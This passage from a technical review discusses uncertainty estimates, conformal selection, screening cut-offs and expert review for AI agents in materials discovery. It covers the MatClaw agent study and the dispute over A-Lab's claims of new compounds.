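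In *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between committee members' energy predictions tracked the true error only weakly for most of the molecules in one test set. Large errors with little disagreement became more common when the members' training data overlapped. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites a similar failure for defects in tungsten, where disagreement did not reflect the error caused by the form of the model.

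A larger ensemble doesn't necessarily predict better. Kang and colleagues combined 25 potentials trained on Materials Project data and used the average and spread of their outputs to predict stability. The ensemble scored 0.135 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), while its best member alone scored 0.128. Disagreement among the potentials is still a good reason to send a crystal to DFT.

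### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set with known answers to put a limit on a model's errors, however good or bad the model is. Jin and Candès adapted it to the choice of a shortlist in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). In a materials search, the method gives each candidate a p-value by counting the unstable calibration crystals that score at least as well:

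p-value = (1 + number of such crystals) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

If only one unstable crystal in a calibration set of 999 scores as well as the candidate, the p-value is 2/1,000, or 0.002. The method then ranks all m candidates from lowest to highest p-value and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most qk/m. Here q is the largest average share of false positives that the user will tolerate.

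Small calibration sets can make the method useless. With 200 calibration crystals, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005. For a pool of 10,000 and a q of 10%, the method must accept about 500 candidates or none. In the test on new candidates, when Kang and colleagues calibrated on 595 DFT results and set q to 10%, the method accepted none for four of the eight potentials.

The guarantee is also limited, because existing methods mainly control the average share of false positives over many repetitions, and a particular shortlist can be much worse (*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, 2026). When Kang and colleagues set q to 20%, seven potentials produced shortlists, and 24–35% of the crystals on them were false positives.

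Even the average holds only if the new candidates and the calibration set are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would not change the probabilities. A search that moves into new chemistry violates this assumption. Kang and colleagues calibrated on early rounds of element substitution and selected from later ones, with a 10% limit on false positives. Of 25 potentials trained on Materials Project data, 20 exceeded the limit. Most went over by only a few percentage points, but CHGNet reached 18%.

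*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) reports that one version of the method stays valid if bad candidates are no more common in the new pool than in the calibration set and their scores have the same distribution in both. This result is little help in a search of unfamiliar chemistry, where bad candidates are probably more common than in the calibration set.

Ryu and colleagues used a related method to decide which predictions to replace with DFT. The user chooses what fraction of the potential's usual error to tolerate, and the calibration set determines the cut-off. With a tolerance of 30%, their network sent 57.8% of the molecular shapes to DFT, compared with 61.9% for disagreement among potentials and 71.6% for random choice. Even a perfect ranking would have sent 54.4%, so the savings are modest.

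They also found that, on one of their three datasets, replacing some of the potential's energies with DFT made it harder to identify each molecule's lowest-energy shape than using no DFT at all. A potential's errors for the same molecule tend to have the same sign, so they cancel when structures are compared, but not if only some of the energies are replaced. An agent choosing among ten structures of one formula should therefore run DFT on all the close contenders or on none of them.

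### Cut-offs for a whole chain

A chain of filters has several cut-offs, and the best value for each depends on the others. Woo, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, developed a method that sets them together. The user fixes the cut-off for the last and most accurate stage. The method then runs every stage on a training sample and fits a joint distribution to the scores, which describes how well each cheap score predicts the expensive one. From this distribution, it calculates the earlier cut-offs that let the most candidates pass the last stage within a given budget. If there is no fixed budget, it minimises

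α × (share of good candidates lost) + (1 − α) × (relative cost)

where a larger α puts more weight on keeping good candidates.

Woo and colleagues simulated a four-stage screen of 100,000 candidates, 100 of them good, in which each stage took ten times as much computation as the one before. They also built a real four-stage screen for long non-coding RNAs, which are RNA molecules that don't code for proteins. The table compares their method with the common practice of passing a fixed percentage of candidates at every stage. Computation is given relative to running the last stage on every candidate.

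| Rule | Simulation, strongly correlated stages | Simulation, weakly correlated stages | RNA screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised (α = 0.5) | 99% found at 14% of the cost | 96% at 50% | 96% at 54% |
| Pass the top 75% | 100% at 49% | 93% at 49% | 78% at 44% |
| Pass the top 50% | 98% at 16% | 69% at 16% | 25% at 13% |
| Pass the top 25% | 78% at 3% | 28% at 3% | 3% at 2% |

In the RNA screen, the optimised cut-offs reduced the cost per accepted candidate by 44%. A fixed rule of keeping the top 50% did nearly as well as optimised cut-offs when the stages were strongly correlated, but it found only a quarter of the candidates in the RNA screen. Knowing beforehand which percentage will work requires studying how the stages relate.

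"Found" here means accepted by the last stage, so the method can't detect that stage's own mistakes. In the RNA screen, the last stage accepted 50,266 sequences, but the dataset contained only 39,785 real long non-coding RNAs, so at least a fifth of the accepted sequences were false positives. The earlier stages removed some of them, and overall accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.9%.

When a cheap stage correlates highly with an expensive one, it saves money because it predicts the expensive stage's results, but for the same reason it adds little independent evidence.

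### Combining tools to reduce their errors

An agent can also try to improve its tools before setting a cut-off. *ChemHAS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a chemistry tool inside an agent that can revise the tool's answer, then lets another agent use that agent as a tool. It adds layers as long as the validation score improves, then tries pairs of the best tools in the same way.

Li and colleagues compared these stacks with a single agent on four tasks, using GPT-4o. The stacks raised average accuracy in predicting molecular properties from 74% to 81%, though one of the five datasets accounted for about half of the gain. Exact matches rose from 34% to 38% when the task was to design a molecule from a description. The stack reached 90% in predicting reaction products, just below the 91% of a specialised model.

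Each task had a test set of only 100 items, so the four-point gain in molecule design could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also say they report only the best-performing results, which makes the gains look larger than a new user should expect. Going from two tools to four did not improve molecule design, perhaps because the tools overlapped.

ChemHAS suggests that an agent can correct some tool errors when it has validation data on the same task. For stability predictions, this would require DFT results for crystals similar to the candidates. A researcher could also use those results to calibrate a single good potential, which is simpler and provides a probability.

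### Passing uncertainty from step to step

When an agent receives a predicted energy of −20 meV per atom, it should pass more to the next step than that number or the label "stable". In the example pool, a useful handoff would include the candidate's 58% chance of stability and identify the hull, the potential, and the set of crystals used for calibration. It should also include how many candidates the agent considered, because the selection effect grows with that number.

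If two structures are close in predicted energy, the agent should pass both to the next model. Suppose two structures of the same formula have predicted energies 20 meV apart, and each prediction has an independent error of 30 meV. If neither structure was favoured beforehand, the ranking has about a 32% chance of being wrong. Similar structures tend to share errors, which lowers this risk, but the agent can still run the band-gap predictor on both and report both results.

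Combining probabilities can also introduce errors. A search for a stable crystal with a suitable band gap might multiply the probability of stability by the probability of a suitable gap. Kang and colleagues found that this underestimated the number of stable non-metals by 3–13%, because the two properties tended to occur together even after accounting for the information available to the model. Directly calibrating the probability of having both properties fixed the error.

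For claims about real materials, the uncertainty should also include DFT's own error. The ensemble in *Errors that matter* estimates this error relative to experiment with almost no extra computation. It was calibrated on measured properties such as lattice constants and bulk moduli, mostly for simple materials, so its estimates for a complicated new oxide involve some extrapolation.

Current agents show little sign of doing any of this. Crystalyse converts an energy into a label, and its provenance record has no error estimate. In the perovskite search that Ko and colleagues describe, the agent forwarded only the lowest-energy structure for each formula. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents could call their method but did not test it with one.

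Yang and colleagues found that low-reliability labels had little effect on the models they tested. Ordinary code should therefore apply the cost rule and route the candidate, and the agent should explain the decision.

### Checking the rejected candidates

Running DFT only on accepted candidates measures a search's precision but not its recall. Also running DFT on a random sample of the rejects provides an estimate of recall.

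With a cut-off of zero, the example search rejects 9,246 candidates, of which about 119 are stable. A random sample of 300 rejected candidates would contain about four stable crystals. Finding four would suggest that the search had missed about 120, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34 to 315, which corresponds to recall between 64% and 94%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would still be enough to detect a screen that was rejecting half of the stable materials.

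About 112 of the 119 losses in the example have predicted energies between 0 and +50 meV, close to the cut-off, so taking more of the sample from that range would give a better estimate for the same money. Some of the checks should still go to candidates far from the cut-off. A predictor that misjudges one family of compounds could place good crystals at +200 meV, and a sample taken only near the cut-off would miss them.

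Kang and colleagues' random sample showed why a guarantee doesn't replace these checks. They set a conformal screen to keep 90% of stable candidates, but when calibrated on the old benchmark, it kept only 74–85% of those in the new pool. After they recalibrated it on random results from that pool, it kept 88–95%.

Agents that search in rounds need random checks even more. In simulated searches through 30,000 crystals, Kang and colleagues let a program choose 250 crystals for DFT in each of 20 rounds. The program found nearly four times as many stable crystals when it chose the most promising ones as when it chose at random. But when it calibrated its probabilities on its own latest choices, which it had just trained on, it underestimated the number of stable crystals left in the pool by 76–80%. An agent using those probabilities could stop the search far too early.

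Kang and colleagues recommend calibrating such searches on results the model hasn't trained on. These can include results for candidates the agent chose, if a different part of them is held back each time the model trains. Another version they tested reserves 10% of every batch for random candidates. With batches of 250, that means 25 DFT calculations per round, mostly on crystals the agent would not have chosen.

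## Human review and laboratory tests

A program can apply a cut-off, but someone has to decide how much a discovery is worth, how much an attempt costs and which chemistry is of interest. If the user doesn't, the agent makes these choices itself. A person can also intervene later by replacing the interatomic potential, removing candidates from the shortlist or re-examining the measurements. The early decisions affect every candidate in the search. Interpreting a diffraction pattern affects only one candidate, but it is the first decision based on a real sample.

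### What MatClaw needed from a person

In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) tested an agent that writes its own Python code instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. Its tasks involved a single layer of CuInP₂S₆, a ferroelectric (a material with a built-in electric polarisation that an electric field can reverse). The polarisation reverses when copper atoms move from one side of the layer to the other.

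The first task was to train a machine-learned potential to imitate an existing one. The agent could stop once the average force error on held-out data fell below 0.10 eV per ångström. It ran 1-picosecond simulations, trained the potential on them, reached an error of 0.082 and stopped. The code worked, and the agent had repaired two software errors without help. But a copper atom needs at least 10 picoseconds to cross the layer, so the training data contained no crossings. The test data came from an equally short simulation, so testing couldn't reveal the problem.

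Zhang and Yakobson then gave the agent the paper that described the original potential, told it to extract the method, and required at least 20 picoseconds per temperature. At 500 K, copper atoms were now across the midplane in 38% of the recorded positions. The error rose to 0.103, above the limit, so the agent kept training and finished at 0.098. This potential was useful but scored worse than the earlier, useless one because its test was harder, so a reviewer who compared only the two scores would have picked the wrong potential.

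The agent was also taught to learn from structures on which its models disagreed moderately and to discard those with extreme disagreement, which were probably unphysical. In one simulation at 1,000 K, only 26 of 501 structures were usable.

The second task was to find the Curie temperature, above which the polarisation disappears. The agent first reported 230 ± 35 K. Its measure of polarisation was higher at 350 K than at 300 K, although it should fall as the material warms. Zhang and Yakobson then added one requirement, that the agent check that a trial simulation had settled before starting the full set. With this change, the agent reported 261 ± 10 K and took 8 steps instead of 17.

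The two ranges overlap, and the second value's smaller uncertainty doesn't make it correct. A follow-up on the bulk material provides better support. The agent found 343 ± 5 K, and the potential's developers had found about 340 K. The agent had reproduced the potential's prediction well, including its error, since the measured value is about 315 K.

In the third task, the agent searched for the temperature and electric field at which the polarisation reverses in a wave along the layer. Zhang and Yakobson supplied the formula for recognising such a wave, and the agent found suitable conditions in 14 simulations with no code errors.

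In what Zhang and Yakobson call guided autonomy, the researcher supplies reading and constraints, and the agent does the rest. The results are encouraging, but each version ran only once, and Zhang and Yakobson wrote the extra instructions after seeing what had gone wrong. Predicting which instructions an agent will need is harder than writing them afterwards. A researcher who can't predict them can still look at the raw curves, which in this study clearly showed the polarisation rising with temperature.

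### Overriding the choice of potential

*An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates the motion of atoms. When asked to simulate copper, the agent found 101 potentials in a NIST repository. One language model wrote a short assessment of each, and another picked one and wrote a justification. The user can read the assessments, and can stop the run and restart it with a different potential. If the user supplies a potential at the start, the agent skips the selection.

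For some properties, the user also had to supply the method. Somasundaram and colleagues compared the agent's results for aluminium with those of an established toolkit that used the same potential.

| Property | What the user supplied | Agent | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy binding the crystal together | One-sentence request | 3.36 eV per atom | 3.36 eV per atom |
| Melting point | Short request that named the method | 868 ± 5 K | 934 ± 20 K |
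| Melting point | Full description of the method | 947–950 K | 934 ± 20 K |
| Energy cost of sliding one atomic layer over another | Short request | Did not match | – |
| The same | Script template from the toolkit | Matched | – |

The agent's first estimate of the melting point was 66 K too low, but its stated uncertainty was 5 K. A user who relied on that uncertainty would have seen no reason to step in. The comparison also doesn't test whether the potential suits aluminium, because both values were calculated with it.

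An override helps only if the user has better information about the potentials than the agent has. A user who always picks a familiar potential could make the result worse. When it is unclear which potential is better, the agent can run the calculation with both and report the difference.

### The A-Lab claim

A laboratory can automate the reading of measurements too. At A-Lab, in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products, and software selects the next experiment. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. A-Lab used several specialised models instead of one general language-model agent, but the chain was similar. DFT energies determined the targets, trained models proposed recipes, and software classified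 each target as formed or not.

The evidence for each compound was a powder X-ray diffraction pattern. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating cell, and their heights depend on which atoms are where within it.

In the corrected version of their paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski and colleagues explain how the software analyzed these patterns. For each target, they trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known crystals that shared the target's elements. The target had no measured pattern, so they simulated one from its DFT structure. The network analyzed each measured pattern 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off. They used the most frequent answer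 as the result and the share of runs that gave it as the network's confidence.

A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the sample, A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise, it tried another recipe.

These steps provided less independent checking than they seem to. All 100 readings came from one trained network, so they shared any errors it had learned. The refinement began with the phases the network had picked, so it could easily miss a phase the network had overlooked.

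### The critique

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the original 41 products and two more that the A-Lab team had made with human help. According to the A-Lab team, the target was the main component in 36 of these 43 products. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of these faults in 35 of the 36.

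| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The Mg₃NiO₄ sample had the right composition but was not the predicted crystal. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the edge of the unit cell shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's cell edge measured 4.203 ångströms, about 26% of the way along, which fits a mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied these mixtures for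 many years.

Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had a more basic problem, because the published model left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two of the starting materials.

For some targets, the measurement couldn't have shown whether A-Lab made the intended compound. The ordered form of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should have a peak at 9.3° that the disordered form lacks, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so the pattern can't show whether the crystal contains any calcium.

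Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had correctly made three of its targets and that none was new, because other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. But they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also posted more data, which supported the claim that the samples contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

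Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, which the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They refined the patterns for the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while the remaining four were inconclusive. Referees checked the new analysis. The correction also says that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the title no longer includes the word.

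The counts of 36 successes and no new materials differ partly because the two sides apply different criteria. Under the correction, a disordered version of a target counts as a success if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition. Mg₃NiO₄ therefore counts as a successful synthesis, although Leeman and colleagues classify it as a known material. An agent that reports discoveries has to meet Leeman and colleagues' criterion. After the correction, A-Lab's result is good evidence that its robots and recipes can make many predicted compositions, but it no longer supports a claim of new materials.

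The two groups still disagree about what some samples contain. Szymanski and colleagues say that all 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included, whereas Leeman and colleagues accepted only three targets as having been made. Leeman and colleagues published their critique before the new fits appeared, so it doesn't address them.

The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

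A-Lab now has experts check this step. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a program ranks several possible sets of phases for each pattern. Experts then confirm the result or, if they disagree, refine the pattern by hand. *Dara* (2025) introduced the program, which is itself an improvement because it considers competing explanations.

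### What each measurement can settle

A successful synthesis shows that a recipe produced something. Further measurements have to show what it is, and no single instrument answers every question.

| Question | Suitable evidence | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Which elements, and in what ratio? | Chemical analysis, for example by X-ray or plasma emission spectroscopy | Most methods average over the sample, including impurities |
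| How are the atoms arranged? | Diffraction from a single crystal | Somebody has to grow the crystal |
| Are the elements ordered? | Diffraction data compared with ordered and disordered models | X-rays barely distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons; neutrons sometimes can |
| Is the sample pure? | A powder pattern in which every peak has an explanation | Glassy material produces no sharp peaks |
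| Does it have the property? | A direct measurement on a pure sample | An impurity can produce the signal |
| Is it new? | A search of databases and the wider literature | Databases are incomplete |

X-ray patterns barely show whether tin and antimony atoms are ordered in a crystal, because the two elements have 50 and 51 electrons and exchanging them hardly changes the pattern. A-Lab reported an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Its predicted pattern is nearly identical to that of a disordered compound known since the 1980s, so a better fit to the same pattern would hardly help distinguish the two.

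The overall fit score can also mislead. According to *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), a wrong structure can score well and a correct one can score badly, which is why crystallographers inspect the plotted pattern before accepting a refinement. Leeman and colleagues point out that a peak the model misses completely may worsen the score no more than a slightly wrong peak shape. But the missed peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong.

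Measuring a property requires a purer sample than A-Lab's rule did. If the target makes up 51% of a powder, the other 49% may cause a measured conductivity or magnetic signal. Even when a sample is pure and its structure is known, its properties still have to be tested.

A compound's absence from the ICSD is weak evidence that it is new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which describes attempts to make 34 database candidates, warns that such a compound may still be in the literature. It cites an earlier project that made seven of 16 database targets, six of which had reportedly been described before.

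Chemists can make metastable compounds, so making a compound doesn't prove that it is stable. An attempt to make a stable compound can also fail. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tried produced their targets, so a single failed recipe is weak evidence of instability. A-Lab never made 17 of its targets, and Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of those failures to slow reactions.

They traced three others to probable errors in the calculations. Attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, kept producing LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT puts 120 meV per atom above the hull. If that energy is too high, the target only looked stable, and checking it against the same DFT data would not have revealed the error.

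### How well reviewers perform

Expert review is fallible too. The A-Lab paper passed peer review with a claim of novelty that its authors later withdrew. Specialists then read the same patterns and disagreed about dozens of samples, partly because they defined success differently. In another case, a careful manual analysis missed disordered parent compounds that Yamazaki and colleagues' program later found. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the automatic validator was usually right when it disagreed with the human annotators.

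Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a classroom project that gives some idea of how much work review involves. Ten student teams at the University of Washington used AutoDiscovery, an agent that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them and ranks the results by how surprising they are. One team gave it 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none of them were worth pursuing. When given real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 leads that might be worth pursuing. The students checked whether the most promising ones made physical sense and compared them with the literature.

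Another student team found that batteries given more diagnostic tests seemed to age faster, and recognised this as a correlation that needed a controlled experiment. Ai2, which makes AutoDiscovery, doesn't report how many bad leads the students accepted or how many good ones they rejected, so their error rate as reviewers can't be calculated.

In experiments, radiologists, including experienced ones, read mammograms less accurately when software suggested a wrong answer. This kind of deference to automated advice was not measured in any of the cases above. In laboratory tests of visual search, people also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Crystallographers may behave differently, but their task has the same features, because A-Lab's software gives them a finished fit and wrong fits will become rarer as predictors improve.

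At 20 minutes per candidate, a reviewer would need about a month of full-time work to check 500 candidates. If an agent flags sound results along with bad ones, as happened in Kraishan's tests, the reviewer would spend much of that month on false alarms.

### A design for review

The review should begin before the synthesis, with the researcher and the agent writing down what would count as success and how the material would be new. If the claim rests on the order of the atoms, they should also name the diffraction peak that would prove it and check that the scan covers its angle. This would have caught the problem with MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄. It would also have stopped the A-Lab team from leaving its claim unchanged when it switched to a disordered model after the ordered one had failed.

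The reviewer should first examine the diffraction pattern without seeing the agent's answer or the predicted structure. The list of starting materials is enough to propose which phases are present, and the reviewer should do this before comparing the result with the software's. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a diffraction specialist checked every automated fit, including against alternative phases. That is a good standard, though a specialist who starts from the automated fit may still lean towards it.

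The reviewer also needs the raw outputs, because an agent's summary can leave out the result that looks wrong. For diffraction, these are the plotted pattern and the difference between model and data. For simulations, they include the curve of polarisation against temperature and the orbital spread that agents ignored in the chromium nitride workflow.

Decoys measure whether the review works. Some should be wrong, such as a disordered compound with an ordered model or a mixture of starting materials labelled as the target. Others should be correct, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 wrong decoys, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%. If the reviewer caught eight of ten, the interval would run from 44% to 97%, too wide to be of much use. Decoys also make errors less rare, which may help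 reviewers stay alert. Short batches in random order should help with fatigue.

Surprising claims need more scrutiny because a reviewer, like any filter, is less precise when few of the incoming claims are true. If a reviewer accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a claim that had a 2% chance of being true before review has only a 27% chance after acceptance. Such a claim needs a second review. For a new material, that review should use a different measurement, such as chemical analysis, because two people reading the same ambiguous pattern can make the same mistake.

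### How much to leave to the agent

The case for more autonomy is strongest for running experiments. A-Lab ran about 21 a day, and its equipment needed attention for only about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half. Waiting for an expert at every step would lose much of that speed. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. Zhang and Yakobson expect the gap between guided and full autonomy to keep narrowing, and the newest models' scores on simulation tasks support that expectation. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so an expert's approval doesn't guarantee that a result is correct.

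The case for expert approval rests on the kind of error that AI systems still make. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist quoted by Chemistry World, argues that until software can handle elements that share positions, a knowledgeable person must determine what a laboratory has made. Scientists interviewed more recently by Ji (2026), in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？* ("Will AI that 'finds' new materials replace scientists?"), compare a good AI system in materials science to a new doctoral student, because it can read papers and propose plausible plans but can't yet judge which odd result deserves a closer look. This comparison is opinion, but MatClaw's first two attempts are consistent with it.

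At A-Lab, the robots worked as intended, and the problems came from how software and people interpreted the results. This suggests that an agent can run simulations and routine syntheses without approval, as long as any mistake would be minor and reversible. An expert should approve the search criteria, any hazardous or expensive synthesis, and every claim that a material is new.

A laboratory can test whether its experts still need to check every routine identification by giving the same decoys to them and to its software. If the software catches at least as many as the experts do over several hundred patterns, including some from disordered compounds and unfamiliar chemistry, the experts can check a random sample instead.
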